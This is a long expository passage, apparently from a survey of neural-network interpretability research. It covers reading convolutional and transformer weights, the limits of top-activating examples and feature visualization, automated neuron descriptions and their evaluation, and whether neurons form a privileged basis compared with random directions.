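Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, start from the weights and add labels later. They wanted to find what a network relies on before matching it to any human concept, because a network may use concepts nobody thought of.

They first unfold a layer's weights into a matrix with one row per filter. VGG-16's last convolutional layer becomes a matrix of 512 rows and 4,608 columns. They then apply the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method in linear algebra. It finds a list of input patterns at right angles to one another, an output pattern for each, and a number called the singular value that measures how strongly the layer amplifies that pattern. For an input x, the layer's output before the bias and ReLU is

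Wx = Σᵢ sᵢ (vᵢ·x) uᵢ

where vᵢ is an input pattern, uᵢ the matching output pattern and sᵢ the singular value.

A layer with two filters, (3, 1) and (1, 3), turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4) and the input (1, −1) into (2, −2). It multiplies the first input by 4 and the second by 2, and these factors are its singular values. The layer therefore responds most to what its two input channels have in common, which cannot be seen from either filter alone.

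For VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the method gives 512 ranked patterns. Another way of unfolding the weights, which treats every image position separately, gives about 1.6 million singular values for the same layer. Praggastis and colleagues found that the singular values from their own version predicted the test accuracy of several families of image classifiers much better. Singular values can therefore give some information about how well a layer has trained, without the need for labels or for running the network.

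Each input pattern is a list of weights over unnamed channels, exactly like a filter, so its weights alone don't show what it means. To interpret the patterns, Praggastis and colleagues ran 50 images of each digit through a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For each digit, they recorded which patterns responded strongly to at least three quarters of the images. Patterns that respond to several digits presumably stand for shared features, and those that respond to only one digit for something more specific. The researchers then optimized images to match each group of patterns, much as in feature visualization.

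The ranking also depends on the arbitrary scale of the neurons. If the first filter in the example becomes (30, 10) and the next layer's weights shrink to match, a ReLU network's output stays the same. But the singular values change from 4 and 2 to about 31.7 and 2.5, and the top input pattern changes from an equal mixture of the two inputs to roughly three parts of the first and one of the second. ReLU also acts on neurons rather than on patterns, so it mixes the patterns again before the next layer. Praggastis and colleagues cite work showing that only inputs closely aligned with the top patterns get through ReLU, which is a reason to study those patterns but not to assume that each one is a separate feature.

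*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies SVD to the attention layers of CLIP and labels the resulting patterns with concepts, without using a dataset of images. CLIP suits this approach because it learns to match pictures with text, so words can serve as candidate labels.

### Reading weights directly since 2025

The recent result most similar to the curve circuit comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that some of its channels store planned moves. Each of these channels has a direction, such as right, and a high activation at a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. Given these labels, the slices between the channels turned out to encode how each move changes a box's position. Applied repeatedly, they extend a plan forwards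 from the box and backwards from the target. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same slices carry back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace them. The game provides unusually clear labels, since a planned move either happens or doesn't, but Taufeeque and colleagues still describe their account of the network as partial.

Other researchers keep the method but replace the neurons with learned features. If n₁ and n₂ are the directions of two features in adjacent layers and W is the weight matrix between those layers, the connection between the features is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, a single number for each position in the slice. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* uses this calculation to follow features for animals facing left and right through the later layers of InceptionV1. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) extracts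 circuits of concepts from vision transformers, using weights that are the same for every image.

Indirect connections remain a problem even with learned features. In *Circuit Insights*, which studies features in a language model, many of the strongest connections are meaningful. But for one feature in layer 20, the words with the largest direct weights are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to what the feature responds to. It gets its input through an extremely strong connection from a feature in layer 18, so someone who looked only at the direct weights from words would have labelled it wrongly.

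In 2021, *Visualizing Weights* expressed the hope that sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, would be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained sparse language models in 2025 and found small circuits that people could follow (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested whether single weights in such models have a purpose that can be described (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026).

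The researchers set one weight to zero, record where in a body of text the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write up to 100 short descriptions of those places, each as a small program. To score a description, they restore the weight only where the description applies. Suppose the model's average prediction error is 2.00 normally and 2.10 without the weight. If restoring the weight in the described places lowers the error to 2.02, those places account for 80% of the effect. As a check, the researchers then restore the weight only where the description does not apply. If that lowers the error to 2.09, the remaining places account for 10% of the effect. A description passes if the first figure is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the description applies to no more than half of the text.

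| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the description | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of the non-zero weights the researchers sampled. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect pass the test on new text. One such weight matters around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted". The two dense models show how easy it is to be fooled. In Pythia-70m, about one weight in eight seems to have a clear purpose until the researchers try the description on other text. The test is also fairly modest, because it only checks when a weight matters, and a weight could pass without anyone knowing what it contributes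 to the computation.

Researchers have also begun to use language models to do the reading. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trains them to interpret raw weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that language models simulate small transformers with up to 99% accuracy when separate code does the parts of the calculation that involve no weights. Predicting a network's output doesn't necessarily explain it, though, since running the network predicts its output perfectly without explaining it.

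In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), a language model writes a network's weights in code, tests the network and revises it, without gradient-based training. This automates what Olah did by hand for the curve detectors. Some of the resulting networks can do arithmetic and classify the sentiment of a text, and others predict activity in the visual cortex better than earlier interpretable models did. The language model has to define what a channel represents before it can choose the weights, so the channels in these networks are labelled from the start.

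## What does a neuron's single output value leave out?

At each position, a filter in VGG-16's last convolutional layer turns a patch of 3×3×512 activations into one number. Many different patches give the same number, so the number doesn't show which patch was present. To work out what a neuron responds to, researchers therefore collect inputs that activate it and look for something the inputs share.

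### Patches that give the same activation

The vertical-edge filter is small enough to show the loss. All three of these patches give a total of 24:

```
 filter           edge        dark stripe     uneven patch
1  0  -1        9  9  1         9  0  1         9  5  0
1  0  -1        9  9  1         9  0  1         6  0  0
1  0  -1        9  9  1         9  0  1         9  9  0
```

The middle column can hold any values, because its weights are zero. Changes in the other columns can cancel out. The left and right columns of the uneven patch each add up to 3 less than the same columns of the edge, so the difference between them is still 24.

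In general, adding a change d to an input x gives

w·(x + d) = w·x + w·d

A change d to the inputs leaves the neuron's total the same whenever w·d = 0, meaning d is perpendicular to the weight vector w. Such changes form a line when there are two inputs and a 4,607-dimensional space when there are 4,608, so the total depends only on the inputs' component along w. For a change in a random direction, on average only 1/4,608 of its squared length lies along w.

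ReLU discards more information, because the edge filter then outputs 0 for both a uniform patch and a dark-to-bright edge. A positive activation still gives the patch's position along one direction, but a zero means only that the total before ReLU wasn't positive.

This loss is not a fault in itself, since a curve detector would be less useful if its output changed with every change of colour. VGG-16's last convolutional layer also has 511 other neurons that respond to the same patch in other ways. Photographs contain only some of the possible patches, so many of the confusing ones may never occur. Interpreting a neuron depends on whether a person can recognise something that the inputs activating it have in common.

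Most methods look for it in the inputs that activate the neuron most. But even for a plain weighted sum, these inputs don't determine the neuron's other responses. Here are two made-up neurons whose inputs can each range from 0 to 1:

| Neuron | Input (0, 0) | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) | Input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 9x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| B = x₁ + 9x₂ | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Neurons A and B have the same minimum activation, at (0, 0), and the same maximum, at (1, 1), but the input (1, 0) activates A strongly and B hardly at all.

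*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and someone knows only which inputs produce those two values. If they guess 5 for every other input, they will never be off by more than 5. For neural networks in general, no other method can guarantee a smaller error, and none can reliably tell whether a new input's activation is nearer to 0 or to 10. The proof concerns the worst case, so real neurons may be much easier to predict, and experiments are needed to find out how much easier.

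### Predicting a neuron's response from photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people can predict a neuron's response after seeing examples. They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people on 767 randomly chosen neurons in nine image models. They left out the models' first convolutional layers, whose filters people can inspect directly.

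The nine models differed in size, design and training. They ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Three others, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, are convolutional networks of different widths and depths, and ViT-B uses attention layers. Two CLIP models learned from 400 million images, compared with about a million for the ordinary versions of the same designs. The ninth was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate distortions of its input.

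In each trial, a participant saw nine images on one side of the screen that strongly activate a neuron, and nine on the other side from the opposite end of the neuron's activation range. The participant then had to choose which of two new photographs in the middle activates the neuron more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For each convolutional neuron, Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the activation over all positions, which leaves out where in the image the neuron responded. Their results rest on the roughly 76,000 responses that passed checks for attention and reliability.

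When the examples were photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time. If people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 60% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest.

Larger models were no easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues had thought they might be, since a larger model has more neurons to divide its features among. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and ConvNeXt and ViT were somewhat harder, though most differences between models were too small to be statistically reliable. Training on 400 times as many images didn't raise average interpretability, and more accurate classifiers were no easier to interpret than less accurate ones. In the two CLIP models, neurons in later layers were easier to predict than those in earlier ones.

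The 80% also comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs lie close to the extremes of the neuron's range. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. In a collection of a million photographs, ten thousand activate the neuron more than one at that percentile does. With photographs as examples, scores dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and were lower again at the 95th and 85th. Participants who saw optimized images as examples scored close to 50% even at the 99th percentile. The neurons that people found easy at the extremes were not necessarily easy for them in the harder task.

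The harder task suggests that people had learned what the neuron's strongest inputs look like and little about the rest of its behaviour. The task might have been unfair if the less extreme photographs activated the neuron for a different reason from the examples. In that case, one might expect the strongest activations to form a separate cluster, but the researchers found that activations tail off smoothly from a single peak. This makes a second cause less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

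Even a participant who always chooses correctly may not know what the neuron detects, because photographs leave the same doubt as they did for the dog-head neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably show whole birds, with beaks and blue sky, so someone could match birds with birds without learning that the feathers matter.

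### One neuron, four collections of text

The choice of collection matters too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two selections from Wikipedia, and online novels. They ran the sentences through BERT, Google's language model, and looked at which ones most activated individual neurons in the last layer.

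On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to people asking about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia selections, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. On the novels, they described characters taking things out, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Anyone who had used only one collection would have found a clear and convincing explanation, but a different one depending on the collection.

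To find out how common this is, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted combination of neurons), and some a random selection. The annotators didn't know which were which. Two people judged each set:

| Type of set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
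|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across the four collections, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. Annotators found few patterns in random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining patterns everywhere. But a pattern in a neuron's top sentences doesn't establish what the neuron means.

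Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences about similar things lie close together, so the ones furthest along any direction often come from the same small cluster and share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the furthest cluster differs between collections. Annotators account for some of the rest, since the most eager found almost three times as many patterns per set as the most cautious.

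These "neurons" are the 768 numbers in BERT's final state for a sentence. They are parts of a running total, and no nonlinear function acts on each one, so the result may not apply as strongly to the neurons in MLP blocks. The 768 numbers do carry some meaning. For about 2% of the neuron–word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the neuron's range in all four collections, which is much more often than expected by chance. But the top ten sentences are poorly suited to showing a gradual trend.

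### Images made by optimization

Feature visualization is supposed to show whether a neuron responds to feathers or to whole birds. If it responds to feathers, an image made only to raise its activation should contain feathers without the beak or the sky. The image also doesn't depend on which photographs are in a collection.

In practice, the image depends on other choices. Offert (2017) points out in *"I know it when I see it"* that optimizing the pixels without restrictions often produces noise that people can't interpret. Researchers therefore add constraints that push the image towards looking natural, which brings in human assumptions about what the neuron ought to respond to. Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings tuned for InceptionV1 didn't suit other models, and that two neurons in the same layer could need different settings. Even with settings chosen separately for each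 neuron, optimized images helped people less than photographs did in every model where the researchers compared the two.

Geirhos and colleagues asked whether a network processes these images the same way it processes photographs. They used the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer because each one stands for a known class, such as a dog breed or a type of aircraft. For each class, they compared the activations in every earlier layer for the optimized image with those for photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

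In the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images had similarity scores close to 0. An image optimized for an aircraft class was about as dissimilar to photographs of that aircraft in those layers as photographs of a cat would be. Similarity rose only in the last third. The optimized image therefore produces a high activation at the end through largely different processing than a photograph does, so it is weak evidence about how the network recognises the class in a photograph.

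The experiment covers only images made for the last layer. An image made for an early curve detector passes through far fewer layers, and the evidence for curve detectors also includes photographs, drawn shapes and the weights themselves. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations show almost anything while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. An outside inspector therefore shouldn't rely on feature visualizations alone.

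### Descriptions written by a language model

Nobody can go through examples by hand for hundreds of thousands of neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, from May 2023, describes a way to automate the work, which many later researchers have adopted, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). OpenAI's researchers applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain the steps:

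1. Run the model on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a language model only the description, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test texts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

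Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. A prediction of 0, 0, 4, 0 gets the full score of 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A prediction of 0, 4, 4, 0, which wrongly predicts activation on the second token, gets 0.58.

OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, but the great majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. In layer 10, single neurons scored 0.147 on average. The researchers then searched that layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to describe, and these averaged 0.718. This suggests that scores were low partly because single neurons are hard to describe, and not just because of GPT-4's limited skill. However, the search adjusted each combination to raise the same score used to judge it. Scores also fell as the model under study got larger.

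A high score doesn't make a description correct. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8 on new sentences. Neurons were active 64% of the time when a sentence contained something that fitted their description, and the description fitted only 50% of the time when the neuron was active. The neuron for "color-related words" was active on violet and pink but not on magenta, and the one for the word "most" was active in "most people" but not in "the most talented artist". The test counted any positive activation, however weak, so it was harder than predicting only strong activations.

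Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten texts, five from those that activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. The mistake affects the score only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong description will almost always get a perfect score.

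They also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the descriptions suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for a different year should change the answer. In tests like this, the replacements had little or no effect. The descriptions could still be right, since other neurons may carry the same information, as with the six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel. But we can learn little about a neuron's role in the model's predictions from a description that matches its inputs well.

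Chen (2026) questioned these scores in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Chen sampled 400 neurons from OpenAI's published data, for which GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160. Chen then tested a rule that ignores the description and predicts an activation of 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every token in the others. The rule scored 0.227 because the files list the five most activating texts first.

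GPT-4 had no access to this order, so its score wasn't inflated in this way. A correlation of 0.16 is weak, since predictions based only on which texts activate a neuron, and not on which words, score higher. But the descriptions do contain some information. When Chen used a newer commercial model, Jev, to make the predictions, it scored 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 when they were shuffled among the neurons.

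Chen found a similar weakness in a common test of learned features. The test marks some tokens in a text and asks a language model whether they fit the feature's description. For 500 features of a small GPT-2 model, the language models were right about 84% of the time. A rule that only counts the marks was right about 97% of the time when given the number of marks the software puts on the wrong examples. Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the best score possible without the description, but doesn't conclude that published rankings of features are wrong.

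### Testing the whole range of activations

A description based on a neuron's top examples may be too narrow. If the ten images that activate a neuron most strongly all show golden retrievers, a language model will probably describe the neuron as "golden retrievers", even if it also responds, less strongly, to all other dogs. People who see the same ten images will agree that the description fits.

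*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) describes a human test that would catch this. The researchers gave raters a description and asked which images match it, then calculated how well the answers correlate with the neuron's activations across ImageNet's validation photographs. Having people label the full set would have cost about $600 per description. The researchers reduced this to 72 cents by choosing the 90 most informative images for each neuron and correcting for that selection. They tested five explanation methods on 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B.

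| Method | How it arrives at a description | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Chooses the concept that best fits all the activations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches the neuron to a concept with the help of CLIP | 0.160 |
| MAIA | A language model runs its own experiments on the neuron | 0.125 |
| INVERT | Chooses the image label that best separates high from low activations | 0.122 |
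| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model summarizes the top images | 0.120 |

All of these correlations are low, partly because a yes-or-no label can't capture differences in strength and partly because raters make mistakes, as they did on about 13% of images in a trial run. Even a correct description would therefore score below 1. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the scores. MAIA can generate and edit images to test possible descriptions, yet it did worse than a method that picks one concept from a fixed list. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because the language-model methods concentrate on the highest activations and vary more in quality from neuron to neuron.

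Linear Explanations can also describe a neuron as a weighted mixture of concepts, such as three parts dog to two parts cat. In an automated version of the test on ViT-B, using about two concepts per neuron raised the average correlation from 0.297 to 0.349. This gain is consistent with the fact that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but longer descriptions are harder for people to use. Network Dissection, an early method that compares activations with labelled parts of images, scored only 0.034 in the same test.

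Researchers no longer need a model as large as GPT-4 to describe neurons in language models. *Circuit Insights* cites work from 2024 that trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write and test the descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) handles neurons with several meanings by having language models sort the texts that activate a neuron most strongly into groups, then write and refine a description for each group. This should work better than forcing one description onto all the texts, but it still starts from the strongest activations.

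Other methods test a description on inputs created to test it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) does this for image models, and warns that some neurons may have no well-defined function, in which case their top examples can be misleading. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a language model writes a hypothesis about a neuron, then writes prompts that should activate it and prompts that shouldn't. The predictions were right 75% of the time, but the neurons came from one of Gao and colleagues' sparse language models.

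Descriptions of ordinary neurons are much less accurate. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports how well descriptions of 100 neurons predict when the neurons are active. Accuracy was 56.5% for an ordinary dense model, compared with 50% for guessing, and 66.7% for a much wider dense model. It reached 86.6% for a model of that same greater width that allows only a few neurons to be active at once, so the language model that writes the descriptions can't be the only reason for the low accuracy on ordinary neurons.

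Neurons can help explain a language model's behaviour even when their individual descriptions are poor. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. A description of what activates these neurons would leave out this effect on the output. OpenAI's researchers had already illustrated the problem in 2023 with a neuron that is active on full stops. It might help the model capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences.

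*ADAG* (2026) therefore asks a language model for two descriptions of a neuron, one of the text that activates it and one of the continuations it makes more or less likely. For the neuron that responds to full stops, the second description could show whether the neuron promotes capital letters. But this description is based on prompts from one chosen dataset, and BERT's neuron 221 shows how much an explanation can change with the dataset.

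## Is a neuron more meaningful than any other direction?

A direction in a layer is a weighted combination of its neurons, and a program can read off any direction as easily as a single neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations 3 and 4. The direction (1, 0) gives 3, the first neuron's activation, and (0, 1) gives 4, the second's. The direction (0.6, 0.8) combines them to give 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5. If such mixtures are as easy to interpret as neurons, there is no reason to study neurons over other directions, and a clear pattern in the images that activate a neuron most is no evidence that the neuron has a function of its own. Two experiments, four years apart, reached opposite conclusions about whether mixtures are as easy to interpret.

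### Top images for random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network had not seen in training and looked for the ones that maximize

φ(x)·v

where φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x. To study a single neuron, they set v to 1 for that neuron and 0 for all the others. For comparison, they chose v at random.

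Szegedy and colleagues began with networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One neuron's top images were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom. One random direction's top images were all 2s with a loop at the lower left, and another's were 2s and 3s with a round stroke at the upper right. When they tested AlexNet on photographs, the top images for random directions again seemed to have as much in common as those for neurons. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

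Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, without a score, and knew which rows came from neurons. But Bolukbasi and colleagues later got a similar result for BERT with annotators who didn't know which examples came from neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation, that similar inputs lie close together, could apply to digits too.

### Counting labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a count. They assembled photographs with labels for individual pixels, covering 1,197 concepts from colours and textures to lamps and whole scenes. Their method has five steps:

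1. Run the network on all the photographs and record a neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its photograph and mark the regions above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either. This ratio is the intersection over union.
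5. Label the neuron with the highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a neuron's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 2,000, and 150 pixels belong to both. The score is 150 / 2,850, or about 0.053, which is high enough for the neuron to count as a lamp detector even though 85% of its marked pixels aren't on lamps. The threshold is lenient, but Bau and colleagues report that the networks they compared rank in the same order at other thresholds. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its neurons match, so ten lamp detectors add only one to it.

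They then tested whether neurons match concepts better than other directions do. They took a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 neurons in its fifth and last convolutional layer. This gave 256 new directions at right angles to one another, each a mixture of the original neurons. The new directions matched 80% fewer concepts than the neurons did. If concepts lay along most directions, the two sets should have matched about as many. The researchers also tried partial rotations, and the number of concepts fell further as the rotation increased.

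The rotated layer still carries all the original information, because the opposite rotation recovers it exactly. If f is the part of the network up to this layer, g is the rest, and Q is the rotation, then

g(f(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x))

where Qᵀ is the opposite rotation. A longer account of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, adds a practical check. The researchers retrained AlexNet's last three layers, once on the ordinary output of the convolutional layers and once on a rotated version. Accuracy was 51.9% with the ordinary output and 51.7% with the rotated one. A network can therefore use the rotated directions almost equally well, although far fewer of them match a concept.

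### Why the two results differ

Szegedy and colleagues looked at only a few top images for each direction, while Network Dissection uses the strongest 0.5% of activations across the whole image collection. The two methods can give different results for the same direction. Zhou and colleagues describe a mixture of neurons whose top images consistently show heads, but across the full collection it matches heads less well than the best single neuron does.

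The results are compatible if random directions often look meaningful, but less often than neurons do. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports this pattern from its authors' experience with InceptionV1.

Network Dissection also requires more than similarity, because a direction must match a concept on a fixed list. The random direction that picked out 2s with a loop at the lower left would score nothing unless the list included such loops. The list causes the method to miss some meaningful neurons too. In AlexNet's first layer, human raters found 57 of the 96 neurons interpretable. They accepted descriptions written by people for 82% of these neurons, but Network Dissection's labels for only 37%. In the fifth layer, where 194 of the 256 neurons were interpretable, the figures were 91% and 71%. The list has too few colours and textures to describe many early neurons well. Even a label that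 fits may not be the one a person would choose. People called one fourth-layer neuron a window detector, but the method labelled it "chequered".

The scoring also puts large concepts at a disadvantage. If a colour covers 10% of the pixels and a neuron's marked regions cover 0.5%, the score can't exceed 0.05, even if every marked pixel has the right colour.

These limits make the number of concepts in a layer unreliable as an absolute figure. They matter less for the comparison, because the same list and threshold apply before and after the rotation. They could still exaggerate the 80% fall if neurons tend to match named concepts and random directions tend to match equally coherent concepts without names.

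Even without this problem, the test compares neurons only with random directions. A random direction among 256 neurons usually mixes nearly all of them, so the test can't rule out that some well-chosen combination is more meaningful than any neuron. Later methods search for such combinations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats neurons, directions and learned features as units to explain.

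### Why a nonlinear function makes neurons special

If a network had no nonlinear functions, there would be no reason to expect its neurons to be more meaningful than other directions. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, show this for a network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂:

W₂W₁x = W₂O⁻¹OW₁x

Here O is any rotation and O⁻¹ reverses it. The hidden activations change from W₁x to OW₁x, and changing the second layer's weights from W₂ to W₂O⁻¹ cancels the rotation. The output is the same for every input, so it gives no basis for training to favor one set of directions over another.

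ReLU removes this freedom. The example below rotates the totals of two neurons, with and without a ReLU before the opposite rotation.

```
O: (a, b) → (0.6a + 0.8b, -0.8a + 0.6b)

                     without ReLU    with ReLU
original totals        (5, -5)        (5, -5)
after rotation        (-1, -7)       (-1, -7)
after ReLU                -           (0, 0)
after rotating back    (5, -5)        (0, 0)
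```

Without the rotation, ReLU would have turned (5, −5) into (5, 0). Later layers can't repair the difference, because totals of (10, −10) also become (0, 0) after the rotation and ReLU, so the two inputs that the original network could distinguish now look the same. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' result that reordering and rescaling neurons are almost the only general ways to change a ReLU network's weights without changing what it computes.

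Zhou and colleagues could rotate AlexNet's activations without harm because they did so after ReLU, where the next layer's weighted sums could undo the rotation. Brown and colleagues applied rotations before the nonlinear function, in a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They rotated the first layer's weighted sums, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same with each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the network's error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept their initial random weights.

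*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a set of axes a privileged basis when something in the architecture, such as a ReLU on each neuron, makes those axes different from other directions. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a layer may represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

By this definition, the neurons inside a language model's MLP block have a privileged basis, but the block's output, which is added to the residual stream, does not. This may explain why random directions did as well as neurons in BERT, where Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a running total of this kind. But it doesn't explain Szegedy and colleagues' AlexNet result, because AlexNet applies ReLU in its hidden layers.

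### Axes that training favours

Training can also favour some axes when the architecture does not. In large language models, a few of the numbers in the residual stream can be up to 20 times larger than any of the others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated this in a model with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They measured the activations' kurtosis, which reflects how common extreme values are and should be about 3 if features point in random directions. It was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations.

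The model didn't depend on these particular axes. When the researchers rotated the residual stream and adjusted all the weights to match, its predictions hardly changed. Models trained with a different fixed rotation at every connection to the residual stream performed as well as the original. The researchers tentatively attributed the special axes to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation with a later experiment on a model of 12 million parameters, in which the effect disappeared when a simpler algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, replaced Adam. An unusually large value shows that an axis is special, but not that it has a meaning a person could recognise.

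We can also test whether neurons are special without a list of concepts, by comparing separately trained networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares copies of ResNet20, a small image classifier, trained from different random starting weights. Individual neurons match better across the copies than they do after a random rotation of the activations, and the match gets steadily worse as the rotation grows. Separate training runs therefore tend to put similar information on individual neurons.

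But the match is far from perfect. Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two networks so that the activations in each pair were as correlated as possible. Making the networks wider hardly improved the match. Except at the smallest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. So training doesn't lead to a single correct set of neurons, even though arbitrarily rotating a trained network's neurons seriously damages the network.

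### Does the network rely on readable neurons?

A neuron can be easy to read and still have little effect on the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by removing neurons from image classifiers. They first measured how strongly each neuron prefers one class:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

A neuron's selectivity is (m − r) / (m + r), where m is its average activation on its preferred class and r is its average activation on all the others. If a neuron averages 6 on photographs of cats and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

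Morcos and colleagues then removed each neuron by fixing its activation at zero and measured how much worse the network became. In a network trained on MNIST, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. They warned that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading.

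But a neuron's selectivity for a class is different from how easily people can interpret it. A curve detector can help recognise hundreds of classes, so it may have low class selectivity even though people understand it well. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested selectivity for features such as curves.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that average accuracy hides what individual neurons do. They removed a neuron that responds to beds from a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Average accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point fall in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only about 0.06 points. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall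 class by 50 points.

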